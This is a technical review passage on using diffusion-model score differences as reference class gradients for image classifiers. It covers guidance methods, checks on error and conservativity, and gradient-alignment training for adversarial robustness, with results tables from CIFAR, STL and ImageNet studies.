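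An adversarially trained classifier is not a good substitute. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, point out that an ordinary robust classifier isn't suited to images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise. They therefore trained a classifier on noisy images with an adversarial perturbation added, and gave it the noise level as an input. On 128 × 128 ImageNet images, guidance with this classifier improved the Fréchet inception distance from 2.97 to 2.85, and people preferred the resulting images. But the noisy-input posterior does not minimize the loss for attacked images, so better pictures do not show that the classifier's gradient is closer to the score difference.

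Training with noise doesn't guarantee correct gradients either. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that the loss doesn't determine the gradients, and Kawar and colleagues show that the proof also covers noisy inputs. Sahu and colleagues give a numerical example with 50 input dimensions, in which they add a ripple to the true class probabilities and shrink it as they raise its frequency. As the frequency rose from 10 to 1,000, the error in the probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34.

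Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true posterior and its divergence from that posterior is ε², the mean squared error of its gradient is at most of order dε/σ², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. This bound scales with the square root of the divergence, so halving it requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter, and they show that this rate cannot be improved. The bound also gets worse as σ falls, so the control is least trustworthy at low noise, where the reference also has problems. They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet all of the smoothness conditions.

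Smoothness also mattered in their test on handwritten digits. They trained two classifiers on noisy images with almost the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and loss (0.4013 and 0.4018). One used smooth activation functions, and the other used functions with kinks, such as ReLU. The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and guided the diffusion model to the intended digit more often. A control network should therefore use smooth activations and be judged on more than its accuracy.

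High noise can also cause problems. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) compared how closely the confidence of two ImageNet classifiers matched their accuracy during image generation. The match was closer for the noise-trained classifier in the last 50 of 250 steps, when little noise remains, but closer for an ordinary ResNet at higher noise. The control needs to be checked at every noise level, ideally starting with a problem like the two-feature example, where the correct gradient is known.

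If the control's cosine is high at a given σ, the reference and the method are working there, and differences between the other classifiers are worth explaining. A low cosine means that either the control or the reference has failed, so the other classifiers' values at that σ provide little information. A claim that robust classifiers have better gradients than standard ones would be convincing if it held at every noise level where the control does well, including the lowest. If robust classifiers score higher at large σ but lower at small σ, they match the coarse structure of the images better, while standard classifiers match the fine detail better.

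## Estimating the class gradient by subtracting two scores

A sweep over noise levels requires the score difference at each σ. Each difference takes only two denoiser passes to compute, but it can be mostly network error.

### The computation

Choose an image x, clean or noised, and a noise level σ. Run the denoiser on x with the class label to get D(x, σ, y), then on the same x without the label to get D(x, σ). Subtract the second output from the first and divide by σ²:

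(D(x, σ, y) − D(x, σ))/σ²

This is the estimated class gradient. The division matters only for comparing lengths across noise levels.

The label usually changes the denoised image only slightly. Thiry and Guth denoised a CIFAR-10 image with and without its label, at a noise level of 50 grey levels out of 255, and magnified the difference 500 times to display it. If the magnified picture stayed within the display range, no pixel changed by more than about half a grey level, or 0.004 on the −1 to 1 pixel scale. Since 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are spaced 0.0005 apart, both denoising passes should use 32-bit precision.

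### Classifier-free guidance and its implicit classifier

The same subtraction drives most modern image generators. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted the benefits of classifier guidance without having to train a separate classifier on noisy images. They also suspected that following a classifier's gradient might improve image-quality measures partly by fooling the classifiers behind those measures, as an adversarial attack would. Their method replaces the classifier's gradient with the score difference:

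guided score = s(x | y) + w [s(x | y) − s(x)]

Here s(x | y) and s(x) are the conditional and unconditional scores, and w sets the guidance strength. One network supplies both. During training, the program replaces the label with a "null" label for a random fraction of the images, normally 10% to 20% according to Sadat and colleagues. The network's output for the null label then estimates the unconditional score.

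Like many diffusion models, Ho and Salimans' network predicts the noise in the image rather than the clean image. Its output approximates −σ times the score, so the difference between two outputs has to be divided by −σ to estimate the difference between the scores. Omitting the minus sign reverses the estimated direction, which changes a cosine of 0.5 to −0.5.

With exact scores, the term in brackets would be the gradient of an implicit classifier whose probability for class y is proportional to p(x | y)/p(x). Ho and Salimans point out that the learned version is generally not the gradient of any classifier, because the outputs of an unconstrained network need not form the gradient of a single function.

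For example, the field (−x₂, x₁) in the plane circles the origin anticlockwise and is not the gradient of any function. If it were, the function would increase by 2π over one anticlockwise trip around the unit circle, but it must return to its starting value. A denoiser's output can contain a component like this, and the usual training loss reduces it only as much as it reduces errors in general.

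This is less of a problem than it sounds for a cosine at one image, because any single vector is the gradient of some function. The rotation matters because it is a sign of error. *Score Shocks* (2026) notes that an exact score has no rotation, so any rotation in a learned score must come from approximation, discretisation or modelling error. The difference between two exact scores has no rotation either, so rotation in a learned difference must also come from these errors.

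Good guided images don't show that the direction is accurate. Ho and Salimans warn that inverting a generative model with Bayes' theorem does not necessarily yield a good classifier. They cite earlier work in which classifiers trained directly generally did better than those derived this way, even in artificial cases where the generative model had exactly the right form.

### How small errors come to dominate

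Let d be the true score difference, and let e_y and e_u be the errors of the conditional and unconditional scores. The estimate is

d + (e_y − e_u)

Subtracting the two scores cancels the large part they share, but not necessarily their errors. Suppose each true score has length 100, their difference has length 5, and each estimated score has an independent error of 2%, or length 2. Independent errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the difference between them has length √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. This combined error is also nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so the estimated difference has a cosine of 5/√(5² + 2.8²) = 0.87 with the true one, even though each estimated score has a cosine of 0.9998 with its true value.

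The next table shows the cosine between the estimated and true differences for other cases, calculated the same way and still with scores of length 100.

| Error in each score | True difference of length 10 | Length 5 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Thiry and Guth's picture suggests that the last column is realistic, at least for some images. The change is at most half a grey level and the noise is 50 grey levels, so the difference between the two scores is at most about 1% as long as the score itself. This evidence comes from one image and one network, and the difference could also be small because the network underuses the label.

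The problem is worse when the classification is confident, because the score difference shrinks with the probability of the other classes. If the gap between two classes' scores has length 5 and the less likely class has a probability of 1%, the score difference has length 0.05, but the error still has length 2.8. The estimate's cosine with the true gradient is then 0.018, which is no larger than chance could produce on CIFAR-10.

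One remedy is to subtract one class's conditional score from another's and compare the result with the gradient of the corresponding difference in logits. This difference doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes certain, so in the example the cosine returns to 0.87. However, the network has to denoise a picture of a horse with the label "ship", a combination absent from its training data, so its error may be larger than 2%. With more than two classes, the result also depends on which rival class is chosen.

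### One network or two

If one network supplies both scores, its errors will probably be similar for the two inputs. A network that blurs a horse's mane will do so with or without the label, and subtracting the scores removes this error. If the two errors have equal length and a cosine of r with each other, their difference is √(1 − r) times as long as it would be if they were independent. With r = 0.9, the error in the first example falls from 2.8 to 0.9, and the estimate's cosine with the truth rises from 0.87 to 0.98.

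Errors that depend on the label cancel less well. The null label appears in only 10% to 20% of training examples, so the network may be less accurate with it. The network also has few images to learn from when a class is rare. If it has memorised some images of a class, its output may shift towards them with the class label but not with the null label.

The subtraction can also cancel too much. Thiry and Guth note that conditional denoisers sometimes ignore part of their input. If a network ignores the label entirely, its two outputs are identical, so their difference is zero even though the true difference isn't.

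Two separately trained networks, such as the conditional and unconditional CIFAR-10 denoisers of Karras and colleagues, share no weights that would make their errors similar. Their outputs can also differ in scale. Suppose the unconditional score has length 100, and the conditional network overestimates every score by 2% but is otherwise perfect. The estimated difference then contains an extra component of length 2 along the unconditional score. If the true difference has length 5 and is perpendicular to the unconditional score, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.37 with that score instead of 0.

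### Checks that need no ground truth

Any correct set of differences has to satisfy two conditions that researchers can test.

**The weighted differences sum to zero.** This follows from the weighted-average formula for the unconditional score, which Sadat and colleagues also prove as a lemma:

Σⱼ p(j | x) [s(x | j) − s(x)] = 0

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, the differences at (0.5, 1) are (0.538, 0) for A and (−1.462, 0) for B. Their weighted sum is 0.731 · 0.538 − 0.269 · 1.462 = 0.

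On CIFAR-10, the check takes eleven denoiser passes, one for each class and one without a label. The weights can come from a classifier trained on noisy images. With correct weights, the sum equals the weighted mean of the conditional errors minus the unconditional error. If the image almost certainly belongs to class y, this is almost exactly e_y − e_u, the error in the estimated difference. The check is therefore most informative for images whose class is nearly certain, where the subtraction is also least reliable.

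A non-zero sum can also come from wrong weights. Sadat and colleagues show that if the weights are a fixed distribution q, the average of the exact conditional scores differs from the unconditional score by the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the true probabilities. The check also cannot detect a network that ignores the label, because the sum is then exactly zero.

Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian J of the score difference is the rate at which component i of the difference changes with pixel j. If the difference is the gradient of some function, these entries are that function's second derivatives, which don't depend on the order of differentiation, so J is symmetric (J = Jᵀ).

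For a CIFAR-10 image, J has 9.4 million entries. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a way to estimate ‖J − Jᵀ‖², the sum of the squared entries of J − Jᵀ, without computing every entry of J. The method draws a random vector v of independent standard normal entries, computes Jv and Jᵀv by automatic differentiation, and takes the squared length of their difference. Averaged over many draws of v, this squared length equals ‖J − Jᵀ‖².

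Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, normalise this quantity as

‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²)

It is 0 for a gradient field, 1 for a pure rotation like (−x₂, x₁), and about 0.5 for a large matrix of independent random entries.

*Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026), a physics study, points out that an inaccurate score can still pass this check, since any score that is the gradient of some function has zero asymmetry. Thiry and Guth's network passes by design because it outputs log-probabilities and differentiates them to obtain its scores. In their preliminary experiments, it was worse at generating images than standard diffusion models.

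### How far learned scores are from gradient fields

Chao and colleagues measured the normalised asymmetry of a standard score network on four image datasets. The asymmetry was 0.0019 on CIFAR-10, 0.0023 on CIFAR-100, and about 0.0007 on both 32 × 32 ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A training penalty on asymmetry lowered the CIFAR-10 value to 0.0008. The penalty also reduced the number of network evaluations needed to generate images from 170 to 124 and slightly improved their Fréchet inception distance, from 7.48 to 7.21.

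They also built a version of the network whose output is always a gradient. Its asymmetry is exactly zero, but its images were much worse, with a distance of 16.66. On each of three two-dimensional datasets, where they could measure the score error directly, the always-gradient networks had a higher average error than the unconstrained ones. Symmetry is therefore a poor guide for choosing between kinds of network.

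Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, concluding from similar evidence that trained networks don't learn the score function. They trained small diffusion models on MNIST, both on the pixels and on a compressed version of the images, and added up the learned score along closed loops. The total must be zero for a gradient field, but it was not zero on any of the three kinds of loop they tried. One kind wandered at random, and the other two stayed where noisy images are common. The Jacobians, sampled in blocks of 64 × 64 entries, were not symmetric either, and the team saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10.

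This is literally true, but any imperfect network would fail an exact test, so the size of the failure matters more. Chao and colleagues report asymmetry values hundreds of times smaller than those of a random matrix. In *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, the trained score had an asymmetry orders of magnitude below the random value but orders of magnitude above that of a true gradient field. Vuong and colleagues themselves argue that errors of this kind need not harm image generation.

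These low asymmetry figures describe single scores, and the difference between two scores may be much less symmetric. Every score contains the term −x/σ², whose large, perfectly symmetric Jacobian makes the asymmetry look small in proportion. This term cancels in the difference. An asymmetry of 0.0019 means that the asymmetric part is √0.0019, or 4.4%, as long as the whole Jacobian. If two such Jacobians have independent asymmetric parts, and their true difference is 5% as long as either of them, asymmetry makes up about 60% of the squared length of the difference's Jacobian. Using one network for both scores should lower this figure, but confirming that requires running the check on the difference itself.

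Even then, the check detects only part of the error. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) splits the squared error of a learned score into the error of its gradient part and the size of its rotational part, and the Jacobian's asymmetry reflects only the rotational part. According to *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024), being a gradient field is neither necessary nor sufficient for generating samples from exactly the right distribution, but it is desirable for learning about the data manifold near a given point. Comparing input gradients with scores also uses the score locally, so a model's success at generating images is little evidence of whether it is suitable for this comparison.

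### How the difference relates to the unconditional score

Bayes' theorem doesn't determine the angle between the score difference and the unconditional score. Two recent studies are relevant to this angle, but both used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on compressed images. Their directions are therefore in the space of compressed images rather than pixel space, and their conditions are prompts rather than classes.

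*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) studies prompts that make the model reproduce a training image. Asthana and Belagiannis argue that at low noise, the conditional and unconditional densities should both peak at the memorised image, so the prompt only reinforces the unconditional score's existing direction. For example, if both densities are round Gaussian peaks with the same centre, and the conditional one has half the variance, the conditional score is twice the unconditional score everywhere. Subtracting the unconditional score from the conditional score then gives the unconditional score again, so the cosine between the difference and the unconditional score is 1.

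They also prove that if the difference is a positive multiple of the unconditional score plus an error at most r times as long as that multiple, its cosine with the unconditional score is at least (1 − r)/(1 + r). For r = 0.2 this gives 0.67. The bound is loose, since simple geometry guarantees √(1 − r²), or 0.98. The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, so the real evidence for alignment comes from the experiments.

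Those experiments compared 500 memorised prompts with 500 ordinary ones for version 1.4 of the model, and 219 memorised prompts with 500 ordinary ones for version 2.0. The cosine was clearly higher for memorised prompts, while for ordinary prompts the directions looked weakly related or unrelated. A randomly chosen memorised prompt had a higher cosine than a randomly chosen ordinary one 92% of the time in version 1.4 and 78% of the time in version 2.0. Asthana and Belagiannis attribute the drop to prompts for which the model had memorised only part of an image.

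These percentages measure how well the cosine separates the two groups, but not how large it typically is. To save time, the researchers gave the network pure noise while setting its noise-level input close to zero. They report the same alignment with properly denoised inputs, but the detection rates come from the mismatched inputs, where the network's output may be far from the true score.

Using ordinary prompts, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *TCFG*, collected 17,000 conditional and 17,000 unconditional scores from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at each noise level. They used a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which each collection is largest. These leading directions mostly agreed between the two collections at every noise level, and the remaining directions agreed less. Kwon and colleagues interpret the leading directions as normal to the data manifold and the others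 as tangent to it. On this reading, the two scores share their normal part and differ mostly along the manifold.

That would favor the subtraction, but the evidence is indirect because the decomposition compares two collections of scores, not the two scores at one image. Directions with nearly equal singular values are also unstable, so the lower-ranked directions might disagree even between two halves of the same collection. Comparing two such halves would provide a baseline for this disagreement.

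Kwon and colleagues also used their finding to improve guidance. At each step, they found the main direction shared by the two scores and removed everything else from the unconditional score. This improved the Fréchet inception distance from 13.26 to 13.12 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 13.36 to 12.65 for the larger SDXL, and from 16.66 to 13.74 for Stable Diffusion 3.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the direction of the difference improved. If the two scores have the same length, their main shared direction is that of their sum. Keeping only the part of the unconditional score along that direction then halves the difference without changing its direction, which is equivalent to weaker guidance. The gains on SDXL persisted when the team varied the guidance strength, so weaker guidance probably doesn't fully explain them.

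### What happens when an evaluation uses the wrong score

Let κ be the cosine between the score difference and the unconditional score. If an evaluation mistakenly uses the unconditional score as the reference direction instead of the score difference, a perfect classifier gets a cosine of κ. If κ is close to zero, as the results for ordinary prompts suggest, the classifier looks unrelated to the data, as in the earlier two-class example.

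A high κ makes the mistake hard to notice. With κ = 0.9, the perfect classifier gets 0.9, which looks like a success. But a gradient that follows the unconditional score, and so points towards more common images, whatever their class, gets 1.0. An imperfect classifier whose gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the true difference could get anything from 0.46 to 0.98.

Switching to the correct reference doesn't fully solve this, because the gradient that follows the unconditional score still has a cosine of 0.9 with the difference. Researchers can use the earlier formula for edge maps to remove the component along the unconditional score from both vectors. But with κ = 0.9, this leaves only 19% of the difference's squared length, so errors in the reference matter much more.

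κ is therefore worth reporting alongside any alignment result, and it takes almost no extra computation once both scores are available. An unexpectedly high value may mean that the diffusion model has memorised the image, so it is safer to compare gradients on test images that neither network saw in training. A high value may also come from a mismatch in scale between two networks, in which case the differences for all classes have components of the same sign along the unconditional score. This can't happen with correct differences, because their weighted sum is zero.

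## Training classifiers to follow score-derived directions

A reference direction for input gradients can also serve as a training target. If score differences are close to the correct class gradient, training a classifier to follow them should improve it in ways that can be measured without knowing the true gradient. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers this way and measured their accuracy under attack.

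### Gradient targets in place of adversarial examples

The question was whether aligned gradients make a classifier robust. Adversarial training would have made the argument circular, and so would copying the gradients of a network that was already robust. Ganz and colleagues therefore trained on clean images only and added a gradient term to the usual loss:

cross-entropy + λ Σⱼ [1 − cos(∇fⱼ(x), g(x, j))]

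Here fⱼ is the logit of class j, g(x, j) is the target direction for that class, and λ is the weight of the gradient term. The sum runs over all classes, so each CIFAR-10 image needs ten targets. The term depends only on the direction of each gradient, whereas older defences of this kind penalised the gradient's length.

Three of the four kinds of target were crude vectors g = r − x, pointing from the image x to a representative r of the target class. The representative was an arbitrary training image of the class, the class mean, or the image closest to x in a limited sample from the class.

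The fourth kind was the score difference at a medium noise level. To compute it, the team trained one diffusion model with an extra label that meant "no class". During training, this label appeared with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and was paired with images drawn evenly from all classes. Using one network for both scores avoided a mismatch in scale between them. The diffusion model was trained on noisy images, so its targets may have made the classifier somewhat more resistant to noise.

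The experiment compared score differences at medium noise with crude targets that are rough versions of the conditional score at very high and very low noise. At very high noise, the ideal denoiser for a class returns the class mean, so the conditional score points from x to that mean. At very low noise, the empirical score of a class points from x to the nearest training image in the class.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the adversarially trained networks were trained against perturbations of the same size. STL is a set of 96 × 96 images with only 5,000 training examples. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

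| Data and network | Standard training | Class-mean targets | Score-difference targets | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% / 0.0% | 81.4% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 55.4% | 86.8% / 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5% / 0.9% | 79.0% / 13.7% | 85.8% / 61.0% | 72.8% / 43.0% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6% / 0.0% | 70.7% / 58.9% | 74.8% / 66.0% | 55.0% / 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 0.0% | 58.9% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 29.3% | 58.1% / 30.5% |

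With the other two crude targets, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reached 42.1% and 46.6% accuracy under attack, and about 80% on clean images. Score-difference targets beat adversarial training by a wide margin on the vision transformer and on STL. Both are hard cases for adversarial training, which works poorly on transformers trained from scratch and needs a lot of data.

The comparison also depends on the attack. When attacks could instead change every pixel by up to 8/255, the ResNet-18 with score-difference targets kept 24.0% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for a network adversarially trained for that attack. But when the permitted Euclidean distance doubled from 0.5 to 1, it kept 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. It also did better than that network on five of seven other attacks, including blur and reduced contrast.

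Adding score-difference targets to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also improved the robustness of a larger CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under the pixelwise attack used in training and from 57.4% to 62.7% under the Euclidean attack.

### What the gain in robustness shows

These results are good evidence that changing the direction of a classifier's gradients can make it robust. Papers still cite them for this, including *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026). It is much harder to infer from the classifier's robustness that the target is accurate.

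On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the class means alone achieved 47.3%, compared with 55.4% for the score differences. The mean of the horse images is a brownish blur, and the direction towards it can't be the correct gradient for the horse class at every image.

A toy experiment by Ganz and colleagues suggests why such a target works anyway. They placed six clusters of points on a line in the plane, alternating between two classes, and trained a small network with and without nearest-neighbour targets. Both versions classified the clean test points perfectly. Under an attack too small to move a point halfway to the next cluster, accuracy fell to 0% without the targets and to 75.5% with them.

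Every target in this experiment connects two points on the line, so it lies exactly along the data manifold. Training the classifier to follow the target removes the gradient's component perpendicular to the line, which the attack exploits. This works even when the target points the wrong way along the line. For a point's own class, the target points to a neighbour in the same cluster, so its direction along the line is close to random.

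The earlier two-feature example shows that a robustness test can rank the true gradient last. A linear classifier that uses the direction from the mean of class B to the mean of class A, (1, 0.2), has 85% accuracy on clean images and 77% when an attack can move them by 0.3. It is almost as robust as the classifier that follows the exact score difference at σ = 0.5, and far more robust than the classifier that is perfect on clean images, which has only 33% accuracy under the same attack.

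So even with exact scores, training on the score difference at medium noise produces a more robust but less accurate classifier than training on the true clean gradient. This may explain part of the 15-point drop in clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Subtracting two scores also amplifies their errors, which could account for the rest. The transformer's clean accuracy instead rose by 5 points. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the gradient term kept this very flexible network from overfitting a small dataset.

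### Edges as a target

Edge maps also work as targets, though they are even cruder. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a transformer on ImageNet and rewarded high cosine similarity between its logit gradients and an edge map of the image. They computed the edge map by summing the squared horizontal and vertical brightness derivatives. At each step, they randomly picked the class for the gradient, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probabilities.

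The next table gives their results for attacks that change no pixel by more than 4/255. All the networks started from a standard pre-trained one.

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Logit gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |
| Penalty on the length of the loss gradient | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.1% |

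Aligning input gradients with edge maps gave about 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, although an edge map can't be the correct class gradient. An edge map is the same for every class and has no negative entries, whereas the true score differences sum to zero when weighted by the class probabilities, so they can't all point the same way.

The length penalty, which has no target direction, did better still. It reached 92% of the robustness of adversarial training, but it needed smooth activation functions. On a ResNet-50, accuracy under attack was 30.0% with a smooth function and 6.8% with ReLU.

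Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues regard the edge result as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. This seems too strong, because an edge map marks where the image changes but contains no information about how a dog differs from a cat. More cautiously, the result suggests that robustness improves when a gradient avoids flat regions, where standard networks' gradients tend to be largest. *DeepDefense* (2025) goes further and proposes aligning the loss gradient with the image vector itself.

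In principle, a network could satisfy the edge loss without becoming more robust. It could add the same function to every logit, which would leave its predictions unchanged. If that function's gradient followed the edges and was large enough, it would dominate every logit gradient. Much the same is true of the crude targets r − x, because they share the term −x across all classes. These networks did become robust, so training must have changed more than a shared function, but a high cosine with such a target would be weak evidence about the class probabilities.

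### Did better targets do better?

Score differences beat class means under attack in every row of the first table, which supports the view that the quality of the target matters. On the transformer, score differences reached 61.0%, against 13.7% for class means. Crude targets therefore provide most of the gain for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and STL, but not in general.

This is the best argument for the score in these experiments, but the comparison is confounded because Ganz and colleagues tuned λ separately for each kind of target. On CIFAR-10, the best value for the ResNet-18 was 0.2 with crude targets and 1.5 with score differences. For the transformer, the values were 0.1 and 3, so the gradient term had thirty times the weight with score differences. The team suggests that better targets should get a higher weight, which is plausible, since a network can follow a good target closely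 without losing accuracy. But part of the gap in robustness may come from the higher weight. Testing all the targets over the same range of λ would help to separate the effect of the target from that of the weight.

The team also trained networks with increasing values of λ and found that robustness rose with alignment. They judged the alignment from pictures, as in the earlier studies. The cosine was already part of their training loss, so they could have computed it on test images to measure how closely the networks followed their targets.

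A fair comparison could show that score differences work better than the alternatives, but not how close they are to the correct gradient. A target with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the correct gradient could easily beat a class mean with a cosine similarity of 0.1. Measuring how close a trained gradient is to the correct one requires a problem where the correct gradient is known.

### Matching the class gradient at each noise level

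Chao and colleagues used such a problem in their work on denoising likelihood score matching. They wanted better classifiers for guiding diffusion models, so their classifier receives a noisy image and its noise level. This avoids the mismatch between clean and noisy images that affects the targets of Ganz and colleagues. Their method also matches gradients of log-probabilities rather than logits, so adding the same function to every logit has no effect.

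Ideally, the loss would be the squared distance between the classifier's gradient and the true one, but the true gradient is too expensive to compute for a large dataset. Chao and colleagues replace it with quantities that are available during training. Let x₀ be a clean image of class y, x its noisy version, and s(x) the unconditional score from a diffusion model. The loss is the average over images and noise of

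½ ‖∇ log p(y | x; θ) + s(x) − (x₀ − x)/σ²‖²

The last term points from the noisy image back to its clean original. A single noisy image could have come from many originals, so this term is random, but its mean over the originals in class y is exactly the conditional score s(x | y). Write the term as this mean plus a remainder. The remainder averages to zero for any given x and y, so the cross term disappears when we expand the square, and the loss becomes

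½ E‖∇ log p(y | x; θ) − [s(x | y) − s(x)]‖² + ½ E‖remainder‖²

The second part does not depend on the classifier, so with an exact s(x), minimising the loss is equivalent to matching the classifier's gradient to the score difference, which is the true class gradient. In the earlier example with one-number images, the last term of the loss is always 2.8 for class +1 and the unconditional score is 2.13, so the loss is zero when the classifier's gradient is 0.67, the true value.

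The method needs only one learned score, because the training images supply the conditional one. Any error in the unconditional score still passes into the target. With the earlier numbers, a true difference of length 5 and an error of length 2, the best possible classifier's input gradient has a cosine of 0.93 with the true difference. Subtracting two learned scores gives 0.87 if their errors are independent, but 0.98 if the scores come from one network and have very similar errors, so the new loss isn't always the better choice.

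The test data were points on two interlocking crescents in the plane, one crescent per class. Because there were so few dimensions and points, Chao and colleagues could compute the exact gradients of the blurred data and measure how far each classifier's gradients were from these. A classifier trained with cross-entropy alone had mean errors of 0.190 and 0.181 for the two classes. Adding the new loss reduced both to 0.052.

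They also tracked the gradient error during training, over five runs. When they trained with cross-entropy alone, the gradient error grew while the cross-entropy fell steadily. Sahu and colleagues' ripple example showed that a classifier can have a good loss and bad gradients, and here ordinary training produced that combination. The averages cover the whole plotted area evenly, including places where noisy data points are rare, so the errors may differ where the data lie.

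A common fix in image generation is to multiply the classifier's gradient by a constant. On the crescents, this raised the gradient's error to about 2.7. The generated points looked slightly more precise but covered less of the data. A change can therefore improve one measure of image quality while making the gradient much less accurate.

The true gradient is unknown for photographs, so the evidence is indirect. With the new loss, the Fréchet inception distance of guided images improved from 4.10 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.52 to 3.86 on CIFAR-100. Chao and colleagues had to keep the cross-entropy term because training on the new loss alone was unstable on real images.

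A classifier trained this way would be a stronger positive control for comparisons with scores than one trained with cross-entropy alone. The reference should then come from a different diffusion model than the one used in training. If training and testing use the same unconditional score, its error enters both the classifier's gradient and the reference, and the cosine between them will be too high.

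### One network for classifying and denoising

Thiry and Guth tried to design a model with correct gradients. It models noisy images and labels jointly, and its training loss is the sum of a cross-entropy term and a denoising term. The network reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same network trained only to classify reached 96.1%. Training took 1.3 hours, compared with 36 hours for the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues.

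The network was modestly more robust to attacks than a standard classifier but less robust than the older joint model. Thiry and Guth point out that robustness requires that, when there is little noise, the conditional denoiser mostly ignore a label that contradicts the image. Dividing by σ² can also make the class gradient unstable as σ goes to zero.

The denoising term in their loss uses the unconditional score, so it doesn't directly train the class gradient. They also tried conditional denoising, which does, and found no difference. This is less surprising given how little the label affects the denoising error. At a noise level of 50 grey levels, their denoiser's typical error is about 14 grey levels per pixel, while the label changed the pixels of their example image by at most about half a grey level. For ideal denoisers, knowing the label lowers the mean squared error by exactly the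 mean squared change it causes, which here is at most about (0.5/14)², or 0.1%, of the error. A network can therefore get the class gradient badly wrong and still have an almost perfect denoising loss.

The loss that Chao and colleagues use has a similar weakness, because its target includes all the randomness of the clean original. This randomness doesn't change the best solution, but it makes that solution harder to find from a limited number of noisy examples. It may also contribute to the instability they saw on real images.

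### Gradient alignment for image generation

Recent work has also trained gradients to follow denoising directions for purposes other than robustness. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* concerns flow models, which generate images by moving random noise along a smooth path. The researchers ran a trained model backwards from real images and trained a classifier to distinguish points on these backward paths from points on the model's usual forward paths. They then used the classifier's gradient to nudge generated images towards the backward paths.

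The team combined adversarial training with a cosine loss to improve this gradient. They added a little noise to a point on a backward path and trained the gradient to point against that noise. On average, this is the direction of the score of the backward points alone. By Bayes' theorem, the correct gradient for such a classifier would be this score minus the score of all the points together. This mismatch matters little when the goal is to improve images, but it would matter if the gradient were meant to represent the classifier's probabilities.

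Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable, and without the cosine loss, they were too small for repeated corrections to help. On CIFAR-10, the classifier improved the Fréchet inception distance of one flow model from 4.34 to 3.47. A score model trained directly on the backward points did slightly better, at 3.37, and needed half as much computation per correction.

### Where robust training stands now

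The accuracies that Ganz and colleagues reported are now far below the best. Researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 models for attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, but only 20 for attacks with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5, the setting in which score-difference targets did best.

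The leading models rely on adversarial training, usually with millions of extra images from a diffusion model. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench used 50 million such images and keeps 42.7% accuracy under the pixelwise attack, compared with 8.2% for the ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained with score-difference targets. Most of this gap comes from larger networks and far more data, since the ResNet-18 they trained adversarially kept only 14.6%.

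*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* adds a second use of the diffusion model to this recipe. During adversarial training, an added term rewards similarity between the classifier's internal features and those of a frozen diffusion model, using a small network to translate between them. This reward does not use the input gradient. For a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, accuracy under the pixelwise CIFAR-10 attack rose from 71.3% to 72.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.1%. Under Euclidean attacks of size 0.5, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7%. On ImageNet, accuracy under pixelwise attacks of size 4/255 rose by 2.1 points for one network and 0.7 for another.

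These gains are small but consistent, and the study includes a control that the work on gradient targets lacks. The researchers trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then used its features as the target. Accuracy under attack fell from 64.1% to 62.6%, slightly below the 63.4% of a classifier trained with no feature target. Training on noisy images alone therefore did not produce the benefit, which depended on what the diffusion model had learned.

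A similar swap would work for gradients. One could train one classifier on score differences from other images of the same class and another on score differences for the wrong class, with λ and everything else fixed. If either became as robust as a classifier trained on the correct targets, the robustness would depend little on the accuracy of the score difference at each image.

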